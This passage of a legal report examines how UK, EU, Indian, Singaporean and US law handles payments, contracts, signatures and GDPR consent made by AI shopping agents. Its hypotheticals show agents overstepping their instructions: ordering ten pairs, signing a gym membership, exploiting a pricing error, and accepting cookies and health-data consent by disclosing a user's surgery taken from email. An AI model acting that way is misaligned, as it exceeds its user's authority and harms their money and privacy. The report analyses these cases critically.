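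A rule that makes the provider pay would work less well for vague instructions. If a user asks for "good running shoes" and dislikes the result, the provider would have to compensate them for a matter of taste. Providers might respond by asking users to confirm every purchase. Small companies might not have the money to cover a fault that affected thousands of users in one night, so the rule would probably need compulsory insurance, as EU law already requires of payment initiation firms. And if a user runs a free, open-source agent on their own computer, there may be no provider to pay.

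## What payment regulators outside the EU have done

Countries outside the EU have different rules on whether a payment may go ahead on permission given earlier. British law still contains the EU's version of strong customer authentication (SCA), but the government has decided to remove it from legislation. India already lets people approve a capped sum first and spend it later. US federal law has no general requirement for two-factor authentication of consumer payments.

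### How the UK is taking SCA out of legislation

When the UK left the EU, it kept SCA in two sets of rules. The Payment Services Regulations 2017, which put PSD2 into British law, require authentication and require a remote payment to be linked to a specific amount and payee. Technical standards add the detail, including the exemptions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can amend those standards, and did so in its *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025). But a technical standard can't override the regulations, so the FCA can widen an exemption more easily than it can change what counts as authentication.

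The government plans to remove this constraint by revoking the authentication provisions in the 2017 regulations, which it has committed to do. It found that SCA reduces fraud but causes customers burdensome friction, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. After the change, the FCA could adopt rules based more on outcomes, which set a goal, such as a low rate of fraud, and give firms more choice over how to reach it. In a joint response, the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees the UK's payment networks, say that SCA requirements will also be removed from the technical standards and that the FCA will put aspects of them into its own rules and guidance.

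The change matters for agents mainly because of dynamic linking. The EU's new regulation would still link each authentication to one amount, but once the British provisions are gone, the FCA could in principle allow a range. For example, it could accept a single authentication for any purchase of up to £100 before 7 a.m., if the payment token enforced both limits. The commitment to revoke the provisions doesn't oblige the FCA to write such a rule. Until revocation takes effect, a British user's overnight purchase faces the same obstacle as an EU user's.

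The FCA's approach to contactless cards gives some idea of how it might use more freedom. In March 2026 it replaced the fixed £100 cap on a contactless payment with limits that each firm may set based on its own view of the risk. A similar approach to agents would let a bank with good controls accept more of their purchases. But the same instruction would then work with one bank's card and fail with another's, which agent companies would find hard to explain to their users.

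Because an agent cannot supply some of the elements that SCA requires, Pinsent Masons, another law firm, considers giving agents their own credentials or writing new SCA standards. An agent's credentials would identify only the agent, so the bank would still need some record of the user's permission.

British banks already offer variable recurring payments, in which a customer authenticates once with the bank and allows a licensed payment firm to make later payments from the account. The permission names the payee and limits the amount of each payment and the total for each period. Banks first had to offer these payments for moving money between a customer's own accounts, and the FCA has supported extending them to bills and other commercial payments. An agent could use such a permission to pay an energy supplier £80 one month and £95 the next, but not to buy shoes from any shop it chose,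 because the shop would have to be named in advance.

### What the FCA has said about agents

The FCA usually holds that its existing framework covers new technology. It departed slightly from this position on 25 March 2026, when its annual priorities for payments included a commitment to consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments". Payment Expert (2026) called this the regulator's most concrete policy commitment on the technology so far. A month later, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, used stronger language in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* (Rusu, 2026), saying that agentic commerce demanded "a fundamentally new approach".

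In July, *The Mills Review*, led by Sheldon Mills for the FCA, was more cautious about the method. It argues that the speed of AI development doesn't mean anyone should "rush to write rules", but that the groundwork for safe adoption has to be laid faster. One of its priority recommendations is that the FCA develop a trusted framework for agentic finance. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the review lists six building blocks for this framework, beginning with data, and that the UK does not yet define an agent's identity. A bank that wants to treat agents differently from other software therefore has no official test for recognising one.

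The FCA took up the recommendation in October. It plans a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. PYMNTS connects this plan with a speech by Rusu (2026), *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. In the shoe purchase, identity would concern whether the software contacting the bank is the agent the user connected. Delegated authority would concern how the £100 limit reaches the bank and how the user can withdraw that authority at midnight. Accountability would concern who is responsible if the agent spends £140. Execution is the least clear of the four, but it would have to include what a bank checks before it releases the money.

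The framework is still a plan. In the meantime, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page published on 24 November, sets out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to have a way of recognising when an agent is on the other side, and of finding out what the customer has consented to and how far the agent's permission extends. They should also consider whether it is appropriate to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

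This leaves the decision with each firm. One bank may refuse every payment instructed by an agent, and another may accept them up to £50. When an agent instructs a payment from the user's main account, the bank can still contact the user, but a mistake could cost the user the whole balance. If the agent pays from a wallet instead, the user can lose only what the wallet holds, but the firm receiving the payment may know little about who allowed the agent to spend the money.

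The UK's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and Freshfields asks whether this effectively obliges them to accommodate payments made by AI agents for customers who want them. The Duty also requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm, so a bank could defend refusing such payments by pointing to the risk of hijacked agents. That defence should weaken if signed limits and single-use tokens become common, because they would reduce the foreseeable harm.

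The company that runs the agent may need a licence. The FCA lists payment services among the activities that may require authorisation, and it warns that calling a business a technology provider does not change whether it needs one. An agent that only compares shoes can probably stay outside the payment rules, but that may change if the company adds a "buy it for me" function.

The FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). The guidance also encourages people to find out what protection they have if a purchase goes wrong. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported on 30 November that the regulator had said agents need clear limits and had given firms examples of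 good and poor practice. The FCA evidently considers advance permission legitimate, even though the SCA rules still hinder its use for many purchases.

The FCA also plans to hold an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, technology providers and policymakers. Pinsent Masons reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed.

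### How India lets people approve a sum in advance

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, requires at least two distinct authentication factors for every digital payment unless an exemption applies. The factors come from the same three categories as SCA. Unless a card is physically present, at least one factor must be unique to the transaction. These requirements are set out in directions issued in September 2025 and in force since 1 April 2026. A bank that ignores the directions must compensate the customer in full for any resulting loss.

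Some exemptions let the customer authenticate in advance. For recurring payments such as subscriptions, the customer authenticates when registering the mandate with the seller, and later charges of up to ₹15,000 (about $158) generally need no second factor. The bank must notify the customer at least 24 hours before each charge and let them opt out. This notice restores some of the time to reconsider that automatic payment removes. It would be of little use for an overnight purchase, which would be complete in less than 24 hours.

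Most of the work on agents concerns the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a system run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) for paying directly from a bank account with a phone. A user normally pays with a phone registered to the account and a PIN, but two features allow payments without the account holder's PIN each time.

The first feature, Reserve Pay, lets a user block part of their balance for a particular seller, which can then collect several payments from it. Banks currently limit a block to the equivalent of $105.44, or about ₹10,000, for up to 90 days, according to Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*. Suppose a user blocks ₹3,000 for a grocer and an agent places three orders:

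₹640 + ₹820 + ₹910 = ₹2,370

This leaves ₹630, so a fourth basket costing ₹700 will fail until the user approves more. The bank enforces the ceiling and doesn't need to see the user's conversation with the agent. The weakness is again that the user must choose the shop before the money is blocked.

UPI Circle doesn't have this weakness. An account holder can name a secondary user, who pays from the holder's account. Under partial delegation, the holder approves each payment with their own PIN. Under full delegation, the secondary user can spend up to ₹5,000 at a time and ₹15,000 a month without the holder's approval. NPCI designed this for people such as relatives and household staff, but Apetrei says the secondary user could be an AI agent. An agent with full delegation could buy a ₹4,500 pair of running shoes at 3 a.m. from any shop that accepts UPI, so this is the closest match to the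 bedtime instruction among existing national schemes. But the caps are the only limit on what the agent buys, and a faulty agent could reach the monthly cap in three payments.

Purchases through AI assistants began on a small scale. In October 2025, NPCI, OpenAI and the Indian payments company Razorpay announced a private test of shopping inside ChatGPT. The first sellers were BigBasket, an online grocer, and the mobile operator Vi, with Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank as the banking partners. A user could ask for the ingredients of a dish, browse the grocer's stock, and pay by UPI without leaving the conversation. This tested whether an assistant could connect a shopper to UPI, but was a much weaker test of what happens when the shopper is absent.

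Sources told Reuters that NPCI had then drawn up a more ambitious plan, the Unified Agent Protocol, under which agents could make small payments without approval for each one. It would build on Reserve Pay and UPI Circle, possibly with different caps and periods. Groceries and other frequent, cheap purchases were likely to come first, and NPCI expected that agents would later respond to sales or carry out investment instructions at a set price. Kanchwala's *India May Soon Let AI Agents Make UPI Payments Without Manual Approval* lists spending limits, identity checks and audit trails among the possible safeguards, and adds that NPCI had not formally confirmed the plan.

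On 1 September, Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that NPCI was expected to present the protocol at a Mumbai conference the following week. On 11 September, Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported that NPCI had delayed it to work on user protection, governance standards, and the risks and liabilities that arise "when agents go rogue". India already had the caps, so the delay suggests that NPCI did not think low caps were enough protection by themselves.

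The central bank has similar doubts. In a speech it published on 7 December 2026, Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. asked whether a customer who asks an AI assistant to analyse their monthly spending has also authorised it to buy something or move money. He also asked how a bank's monitoring could distinguish a payment the customer authorised from one an agent made with the customer's genuine credentials but against their intentions (Prokerala, *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks*, 2026). UPI Circle partly addresses the second problem, because the bank could at least tell an agent registered as a secondary user from the account holder. The bank would still have to work out what the customer had intended.

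### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, deals with delegation indirectly, through guidelines on electronic payments that it last revised in 2024. Under these guidelines, account users should not voluntarily disclose their access codes to any third party, which on its face includes an agent company. A payment counts as unauthorised only if it took place without the user's actual or imputed knowledge and consent. A bank could argue that someone who told an agent to shop had imputed knowledge of what it bought. Another measure makes it harder for agents to log in as their users. Since 2024, the major retail banks have been phasing out one-time login codes for customers with a digital security token on their phone.

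In the US, the federal texts most relevant to permission to pay predate shopping agents and don't mention them. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the federal bank supervisors coordinate, issued guidance on authentication in August 2021. It recommends multi-factor authentication, or controls of equivalent strength, where a bank's risk assessment finds a single factor inadequate. The guidance also covers authenticating applications and devices that connect to a bank's systems, so the supervisors were already used to software having its own credentials. It doesn't require a customer to approve each purchase.

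US federal law is stricter about recurring debits from a consumer's account. Under Regulation E, the consumer must authorise them in advance in a signed or similarly authenticated writing, and can stop one by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. This rule doesn't cover a single purchase, such as a pair of shoes that an agent buys overnight. That purchase can go through if the issuer approves it, and US law mainly governs who bears any loss afterwards.

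The table gives the position in early December 2026:

| Jurisdiction | When the person must act | Limit on delegated payments | Binding rule or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | At each payment, unless an exemption or an earlier permission to a named payee applies | No general cap for agents; the customer sets limits for variable recurring payments | SCA is binding; the FCA's November text on agents is guidance |
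| India, Reserve Pay | When blocking the money for a seller | About ₹10,000 for up to 90 days | Binding authentication directions; banks apply the cap |
| India, UPI Circle with full delegation | When naming the secondary user | ₹5,000 a payment and ₹15,000 a month | Binding authentication directions; NPCI sets the caps |
| Singapore | Depends on the bank's authentication process | No cap specific to agents | Guidelines |
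| US | At the start of a series of recurring debits; no federal rule for a single purchase | No federal cap | Regulation E is binding; the 2021 text on authentication is guidance |

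## Electronic signatures and contracts made by software

A successful payment does not settle whether the user agreed to the purchase. That depends on contract law and, for some documents, on signature law. Under a US model statute from 1999, two programs can make a contract without either owner taking part at the time. The European Union leaves the rules on making contracts largely to its member states but regulates signatures, which it reserves for humans.

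Most purchases need no signature, but many other transactions do. Smedinghoff (2002) reported in *The Legal Requirements for Creating Secure and Enforceable Electronic Transactions* that over 5,500 sections of Georgia's laws and over 8,000 of Ohio's required some kind of signed writing. Amending them one by one would have taken decades, so American lawmakers wrote general rules that apply to nearly all of them.

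### How American law provides for programs

The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued in 1999 and every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program used "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without a person's review, a definition that an AI shopping agent easily meets. The drafters had in mind an online bookshop that confirms orders automatically and a carmaker's computer that reorders parts. They also expected that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

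Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. If a user's agent orders through a shop's automated checkout, neither side can escape the contract merely because no person reviewed the order. A program can also contract with a person, such as a shopkeeper who reads the agent's order and accepts it.

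According to UETA's official comments, the intention needed to form a contract comes from the "programming and use" of the machine. The law firm Proskauer points out that this assumes the programmer and the user want much the same thing. That was a fair assumption when a carmaker used its own ordering system. However, a shopping agent's developer might design it to favour a shop that has a deal with the developer, even if another shop offers the user better value.

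Section 9 deals with who is bound. It attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the comments extend this to acts of the person's electronic agent. The shop can prove the connection by any means, including a security procedure such as a password or cryptographic key. The user can respond with evidence of forgery or evidence that a criminal had taken over the agent.

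Congress passed the federal E-SIGN Act a year later. *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, the Act's text in the U.S. Code, prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents took part, if the agents' action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't explain what makes an action attributable, so courts must look to other law. Under the U.S. Code's definition, an electronic agent acts without review by an individual "at the time of the action or response". Software can therefore still be an electronic agent when a user approved its spending limits hours before it acted.

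A state that adopts UETA in its standard form can apply it in place of E-SIGN's general rules. New York has its own signature law, which doesn't mention electronic agents. Proskauer suggests that a New York court might apply E-SIGN to them or look to UETA for guidance.

### What "intent to sign" means when a program signs

UETA and E-SIGN both define an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". Clicking "I agree" can qualify. Under both laws, a person can be a company but not a program, so the intent has to come from whoever uses the agent.

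A person can form that intent before the document exists. One of UETA's examples is a computer that issues a purchase order in its owner's name when stock reaches a certain level. The Act attributes both the order and the signature to the owner, even if the owner never saw the order. By the same reasoning, a user who tells an agent to buy running shoes intends it to take the steps such a purchase normally requires.

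The instruction has to cover a legally significant act, though. Suppose the user asks an agent to find out what a gym charges, and the agent clicks "I agree" on a twelve-month membership to reach the price list. The click came from the user's software, but the user asked only for information and did not mean to sign anything. Under Section 9, the effect of a signature depends on the context and surrounding circumstances, so the user has a good argument against being bound. The gym would reply that it saw an ordinary click and could not have known about the instruction.

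Proving who signed may be harder than settling the legal theory. Westlaw Today's *E-Sign Works* (2021) describes American cases in which employees denied signing arbitration agreements online. Many courts accepted a unique login and password as proof. But a Texas court held that requiring two sets of logins and passwords was not enough to decide the matter without a trial, and a California court refused to enforce an agreement because managers might have been able to sign for the employee through a back door.

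Those courts needed to know whether the employee or someone else had signed. If an agent has the user's password, a successful login no longer shows that the user was present. Under UETA the shop may not need to show the user's presence, because it can rely on the agent's act. It then has to prove that the agent was working for the user and not for someone who had stolen the password.

### Ten pairs instead of one

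Suppose an American user asks for one pair of shoes at $89 and the agent orders ten, for $890. Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors in records sent between the parties, but the part that looks most useful to the user probably doesn't apply.

Section 10(2) protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". If a user buying shoes typed "10" instead of "1" at a shop's automated checkout, they could avoid the order if the checkout gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. They would also have to notify the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return the shoes, and not have used or benefited from them. They could not avoid the order if a confirmation screen had shown "10 pairs, $890".

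In our case, the error came from the user's own program, not from the user's typing. Under the official comments, section 10(2) covers only human error. A mistake by an electronic agent is a "system error", which must be resolved under other rules.

Some lawyers read the section more generously. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, use the example of an agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They argue that section 10(2) lets customers reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and the Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view. A confirmation prompt is a sensible feature for companies to build into agents, since it would catch many such mistakes, but the text of the section doesn't support this reading well. At most, a user who mistyped an instruction might treat the agent as the *provider's* electronic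 agent and use the section against the provider, which would not obviously cancel a contract with the shop.

Section 10(1) may help if the user and the shop had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. It protects a party who followed the procedure if the other party didn't and would have caught the mistake by following it. Signed limits such as AP2's could be such a procedure. If the user's limit was one pair and the shop skipped the agreed check, the user could try to avoid the order. The shop would probably answer that the agent also broke the procedure by sending an order outside the limit.

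Otherwise the general law of mistake applies, and the shop's terms cannot exclude it. Under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, a party can escape a contract because of its own mistake only if the mistake concerns a basic assumption and materially affects the bargain, and the party does not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other party must have had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

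A shop might have reason to suspect an error if someone orders ten pairs in the same size to a private address, but ten pairs in different sizes could be for a running club. The user also has to explain why the shop should bear the risk when it didn't choose the agent. Stern and Greenwood ask whether agents are so widely known to be unreliable that customers accept the risk simply by using them. If courts decide that they do, the law of mistake will rarely help those customers.

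### Three levels of signature in the EU

The European Union's eIDAS Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), doesn't affect national or EU rules on how people make contracts or what form a contract must have. It doesn't stop a French or Polish court from accepting that an agent can order shoes for its user. It becomes relevant when a law or another party requires a signature.

A simple electronic signature is any data that a signatory attaches to other data, or logically associates with it, in order to sign. A typed name at the end of an email can qualify. An advanced signature must meet four requirements in Article 26 of the European Union's regulation:

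- It is uniquely linked to the signatory.
- It can identify the signatory.
- The signatory creates it with signing data that they can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control.
- It is linked to the document so that any later change is detectable.

A qualified signature is an advanced signature made with a certified device and based on a certificate from a supervised provider. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature throughout the EU. Courts can't reject the simpler kinds solely because they are electronic or not qualified, but their value as evidence varies.

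At every level of electronic signature, the signatory is a natural person, meaning a human being. The certificate for a qualified signature links the signing data to that person, so the recipient of a document can tell who signed it. If software could be the signatory, the certificate would identify a program that has no property and cannot be sued, and the recipient would still have to find out who was responsible for it.

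The sole-control requirement makes it harder to delegate signing to an agent. An agent with a copy of the user's signing key could sign at any time, so the key would no longer be under the user's sole control. eIDAS does allow the key to be kept off the user's own device, on a remote signing device that a qualified provider manages for the signatory. But the provider keeps the key so that the signatory can use it, and an agent company whose software could activate it at any time would defeat this arrangement.

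If a user chooses and approves a batch of existing documents, the user arguably still controls the key, even if software applies the signatures later. That argument is much weaker when the agent will negotiate the documents overnight, because the agent then decides what the key signs.

An agent that types the user's name as a simple electronic signature can plausibly be described as a tool the user signs with. Such a signature is weak evidence, but it may be enough for a low-value contract.

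### Seals for companies

Companies can instead use an electronic seal, which only a legal person, such as a company or public body, can create. A seal shows where a document came from and that nobody has changed it. A utility can seal a million bills overnight without an employee opening any of them. For an advanced seal, the company must control the sealing data, but the regulation omits the word "sole" that it uses for signatures.

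A company's AI purchasing agent could therefore put the company's seal on an order with no employee present. The seal is good evidence that the order came from the company, but whether the order binds the company to buy depends on national contract law. A seal also doesn't automatically satisfy a law that requires a person's signature. Consumers have no equivalent to the seal because they are natural persons, who can only sign.

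### What the identity wallet adds

An EU regulation of 2024 added the European Digital Identity Wallet to eIDAS. People can use this app to store proof of identity and other official attestations, choose which details to share, and make qualified signatures, the strongest kind. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, people using a wallet in a personal capacity can sign for free. Many people have never had a qualified signature, so the wallet could make them far more common.

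The wallet lets users present their identity data under their "sole control", and the regulation defines strong user authentication in nearly the same terms as PSD2. An agent could prepare a lease and send it to the user's phone, where the user might sign it in seconds, but the agent could not sign it overnight without the user.

Wallets might still help agents prove their authority. They can hold attestations of "attributes", which include a permission belonging to a person or an object. A future attestation might confirm that a specific agent may order office supplies for a company. The regulation doesn't create an attestation like this for AI agents, but its definitions seem broad enough to allow one.

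Every member state must provide a wallet by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three had. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official as saying practically no country would meet the deadline, partly because the Commission was still developing certification requirements.

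### Why the user is bound

Even where a statute recognises contracts made by programs, there must be a reason to hold the user to them. The simplest is that a program is a tool. UETA's comments take this view, reasoning that a tool has no will of its own, so whoever employs it is responsible for its results. Shops can then rely on an order without asking how the software arrived at it. But the theory gives a crude answer when the software does something its user had forbidden. Under it, a user who tells an agent to order only one item is still responsible if the agent orders ten.

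The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, offers a more detailed analogy. A human buyer with authority to spend €100 generally can't bind their employer to a €140 purchase, unless the buyer has apparent authority to spend more. If the same rule applied to software, the user's limits would matter, especially if the seller could see them, because a shop that accepted a €140 order despite a visible €100 limit could hardly claim to have been misled.

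Unlike software, however, a human agent accepts the job and can be sued for exceeding their authority. Supporters of the analogy can answer that the dispute is between the user and the shop, so the question is whether the user gave authority, not whether the program accepted it. Stern and Greenwood also consider whether the company providing the AI agent might itself be the user's agent in the legal sense. The company could then owe the user duties of loyalty, and there would be someone to sue.

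A third theory relies on the objective appearance of assent. Common-law courts generally ask what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood, and ignore private intentions. A shop that receives a completed order and a valid payment reasonably believes that someone wants the shoes. The theory explains the ordinary case well without having to define what the software is. It also limits the user's liability, because a shop cannot reasonably rely on an order that is obviously a mistake. The theory is harder to apply when the shop also uses software, because no person reads the order and could notice that it looks wrong.

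Kis (2004) argued in *Contracts and Electronic Agents* that existing principles did not provide an appropriate framework for contracts made by software. More recent work tends to defend those principles. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, describe a Stanford white paper's argument that a system's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

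### Whose knowledge counts: Quoine v B2C2

The best-known test of these theories is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, after an oversight at Quoine, the exchange's own trading program stopped placing orders and the market emptied. B2C2's program had a fallback price for such conditions of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate.

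Quoine's software then closed the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, buying ether for them at B2C2's price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have fetched about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Nobody at either company had approved the trades. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had mistakenly believed they were trading at roughly market prices. Under Singapore law, this defence depends partly on what the other side knew about the mistake. B2C2's program could not have knowledge in the legal sense, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

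The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. It asked whether he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, or intending to exploit such a mistake. He had done neither, so the trades stood. The majority could reason this way because the programs were deterministic. They always produced the same output from the same input, so the programmer's choices had fixed in advance what they would do.

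Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and the trades could be undone.

The tool theory fits the majority's result, since a machine did what its maker set it to do. Agency law is less helpful, because B2C2 had authorised its program to trade at the fallback price. The objective theory can support either side, depending on whether the reasonable observer is B2C2's programmer in advance or a trader looking at the price afterwards.

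An AI agent makes the majority's test much harder to apply. Suppose a shop misplaces a decimal point and offers €89 shoes for €0.89, and an agent buys ten pairs while its user is asleep. The engineers who built the agent never considered shoe purchases. A court that looks only at what these people knew would find that none of them knew of the mistake. Yet the agent's log might contain the sentence "this price is probably an error, so order quickly". A court could hardly ignore this, but the majority's test provides no obvious way to take it into account.

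Mance's approach works better because it doesn't require the court to find a programmer who foresaw the event. But it makes automated contracts less certain, since a trader could never be sure that an unusually good price would stand after a person reviewed it. That uncertainty seems acceptable for consumer purchases. It is more serious on exchanges, where a single trade may lead to hundreds of others before anyone looks.

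### Model rules for automated contracts

In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a state enacts it. Under the model law, courts cannot deny a contract legal effect solely because no human took part in forming it. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, the law attributes the actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, and an unexpected result alone is not grounds for denying that attribution.

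Under a separate article of the model law, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The order for ten pairs of shoes would still count as the user's, but the shop could not enforce it if the error should have been obvious. This doesn't completely solve the problem in *Quoine*, because a court still has to decide what a shop run by software should have known.

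The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers, published model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Under these rules, the assistant's acts count as the consumer's, and the usual duties to inform consumers still apply when an assistant concludes the contract. The rules also address conflicts of interest, such as a deal between the assistant's developer and a shop it favours. They are proposals, not EU law, but they would fill a gap in eIDAS, which covers signatures but not whether an unsigned order by an agent binds its user.

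### Acts that still need the person

| Act | Can an agent complete it? | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online purchase | Usually | Give the instruction |
| Contract that US law requires to be signed | Usually, if the agent's act is attributable to the user | Intend the program to sign for them |
| Qualified signature in the EU | No | Sign with data under their sole control |
| Company seal in the EU | Yes, if the company sets this up | Nothing at the time; the company controls the sealing data |
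| Notarised document | No | Appear before the notary, by video where the law allows it |
| Will | No | Sign, generally before witnesses |

UETA and E-SIGN both let a notary sign electronically, but neither removes the notary's other duties. In UETA's example, the buyer of a house wants to email a notarised purchase agreement, and the notary still has to be in the room to check the buyer's identity. Many states have since allowed notaries to check identity by video, and these laws spread faster after the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Westlaw Today. Even by video, the notary has to see a person, and an official administering an oath likewise needs a person to swear it.

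Wills fall outside both American statutes. E-SIGN also excludes adoption, divorce and court documents. States can pass their own laws allowing electronic wills, but the general rule on electronic agents doesn't apply to the excluded documents. E-SIGN also excludes notices of eviction, water or power disconnection, and health insurance cancellation. A person might never see such a notice if it were sent electronically, and an agent that sorts its user's email could increase that risk.

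In Europe, formal requirements for signing vary with national law. In Germany, a contract to sell a house needs a notary, and a time limit in an employment contract needs a handwritten or qualified electronic signature. In England, a will generally needs two witnesses who are present together when the person signs or acknowledges it.

A human representative can do some of these things for someone else. A German house buyer can send someone with a power of attorney to the notary, who can question them and explain the contract. An AI agent cannot act as that representative, though it can draft the papers and book the appointment. Other acts are so personal that the law allows no substitute. Both partners must attend a German wedding in person and cannot send a relative, a lawyer or an AI agent to say yes.

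## Consent that must come from the person

An AI agent can't marry on its user's behalf, but it can click "I agree", which is enough for many legal purposes. Lawmakers sometimes require a click so that a person will learn something before choosing. An agent that clicks instead may meet the formal requirement without the user ever seeing that information.

### What the GDPR means by consent

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent is freely given if the person can refuse without suffering for it, specific if it covers a stated purpose, and informed if the person knows at least who will use the data and why. Unambiguous consent requires a statement or a clear affirmative action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and it must make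 withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

Health data and some other sensitive data have stronger protection. A company that relies on consent to use them needs *explicit* consent, which data protection authorities take to mean an express statement, such as a signed form or a ticked box beside a sentence describing the use.

Suppose a user's only instruction to an agent is to buy running shoes for up to €100. Much of the shop's use of the buyer's data needs no consent. For example, it can use their address to deliver the shoes because it couldn't otherwise perform the contract. But during the night the agent also presses "accept all" on the shop's banner about advertising cookies. It then opens a fitting tool on the site, enters the user's knee operation, which it knows about from their email, and ticks a box agreeing to the use of health data.

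| Condition | Advertising cookies | Health data |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Possible, if the shop also serves people who refuse | Possible, if the user can buy shoes without the tool |
| Specific | No; the instruction doesn't mention advertising | No; the instruction doesn't mention health |
| Informed | No; the user doesn't know the shop or its advertising partners | No; the user doesn't know who will receive the data |
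| Clear affirmative action | Doubtful; only the agent clicked | Doubtful; only the agent clicked |
| Explicit | Not required | No; the user made no statement about health data |

In *Orange România* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered contracts in which a phone company's sales staff had ticked a box saying that customers agreed to the company keeping copies of their identity documents. The customers then signed the contracts. The court held that such a contract didn't prove consent. The ruling doesn't settle whether a shopping agent's tick counts as the user's consent, because the agent works for the user, whereas the sales staff worked for the company that wanted the data. But it shows that a ticked box is weak evidence of consent when the person concerned didn't tick it.

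A more precise instruction could change the result. The GDPR's preamble lists choosing technical settings as an example of an affirmative action, so a user could arguably consent through a setting in the agent. The instruction "Accept cookies for visitor statistics, refuse them for advertising" is specific about purposes, though the user wouldn't know which shops will set the cookies. If the user names one shop and lets the agent mention the knee operation there to get a better fit, they have chosen the recipient, the data and the purpose. The agent then only delivers the user's own statement, which might meet the standard for explicit consent if the shop could prove what the user said.

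### Should an agent be able to consent?

People often give poorly informed consent themselves. *Innovation opportunities*, part of a report on agents by the ICO, the UK's data protection authority, cites a survey in which two in five adults admitted to never reading cookie policies or settings. The ICO is keen to explore agents that read these texts and compare them with what their users want. An agent can read every policy with the same care, and deceptive banner designs may affect it less than they affect a person. However, the ICO describes its reports on new technologies as early thinking, not guidance. An agent can also check a policy for its user without agreeing to it on the user's behalf.

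iubenda's *AI agents are shopping on your behalf* (2026) takes the opposite view. The company, which sells software for managing consent, argues that when an agent dismisses a banner to finish its task, no informed and freely given consent exists. It adds that agents act on preferences that users built up over years of clicking through banners, often without making a deliberate choice. An agent that learned from this history would mistake impatience for a wish to be tracked. It might also accept everything simply because that is the quickest way to the checkout.

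Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, allows for consent through agents in some cases. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) discusses agents that contact outside services, which then ask for consent to further uses of data. Such requests can be legitimate if users understand whom they are dealing with and the agent isn't allowed to consent automatically "without some kind of control". The guide is for organisations and doesn't cover agents that people use at home, but its suggestions would suit those agents too. People could sort their permissions by type of data, use and recipient, keep lists of what they allow and refuse, and change their minds at any time.

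This kind of control seems sufficient for low-risk choices that the user has described precisely, but it is much less convincing for health data. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the UK authority warned that explicit consent may be difficult with agents unless people have a genuine choice, such as being able to use the system without sensitive data. The shoe buyer in the example did not have that choice, because the agent took information about their knee operation from their email without asking.

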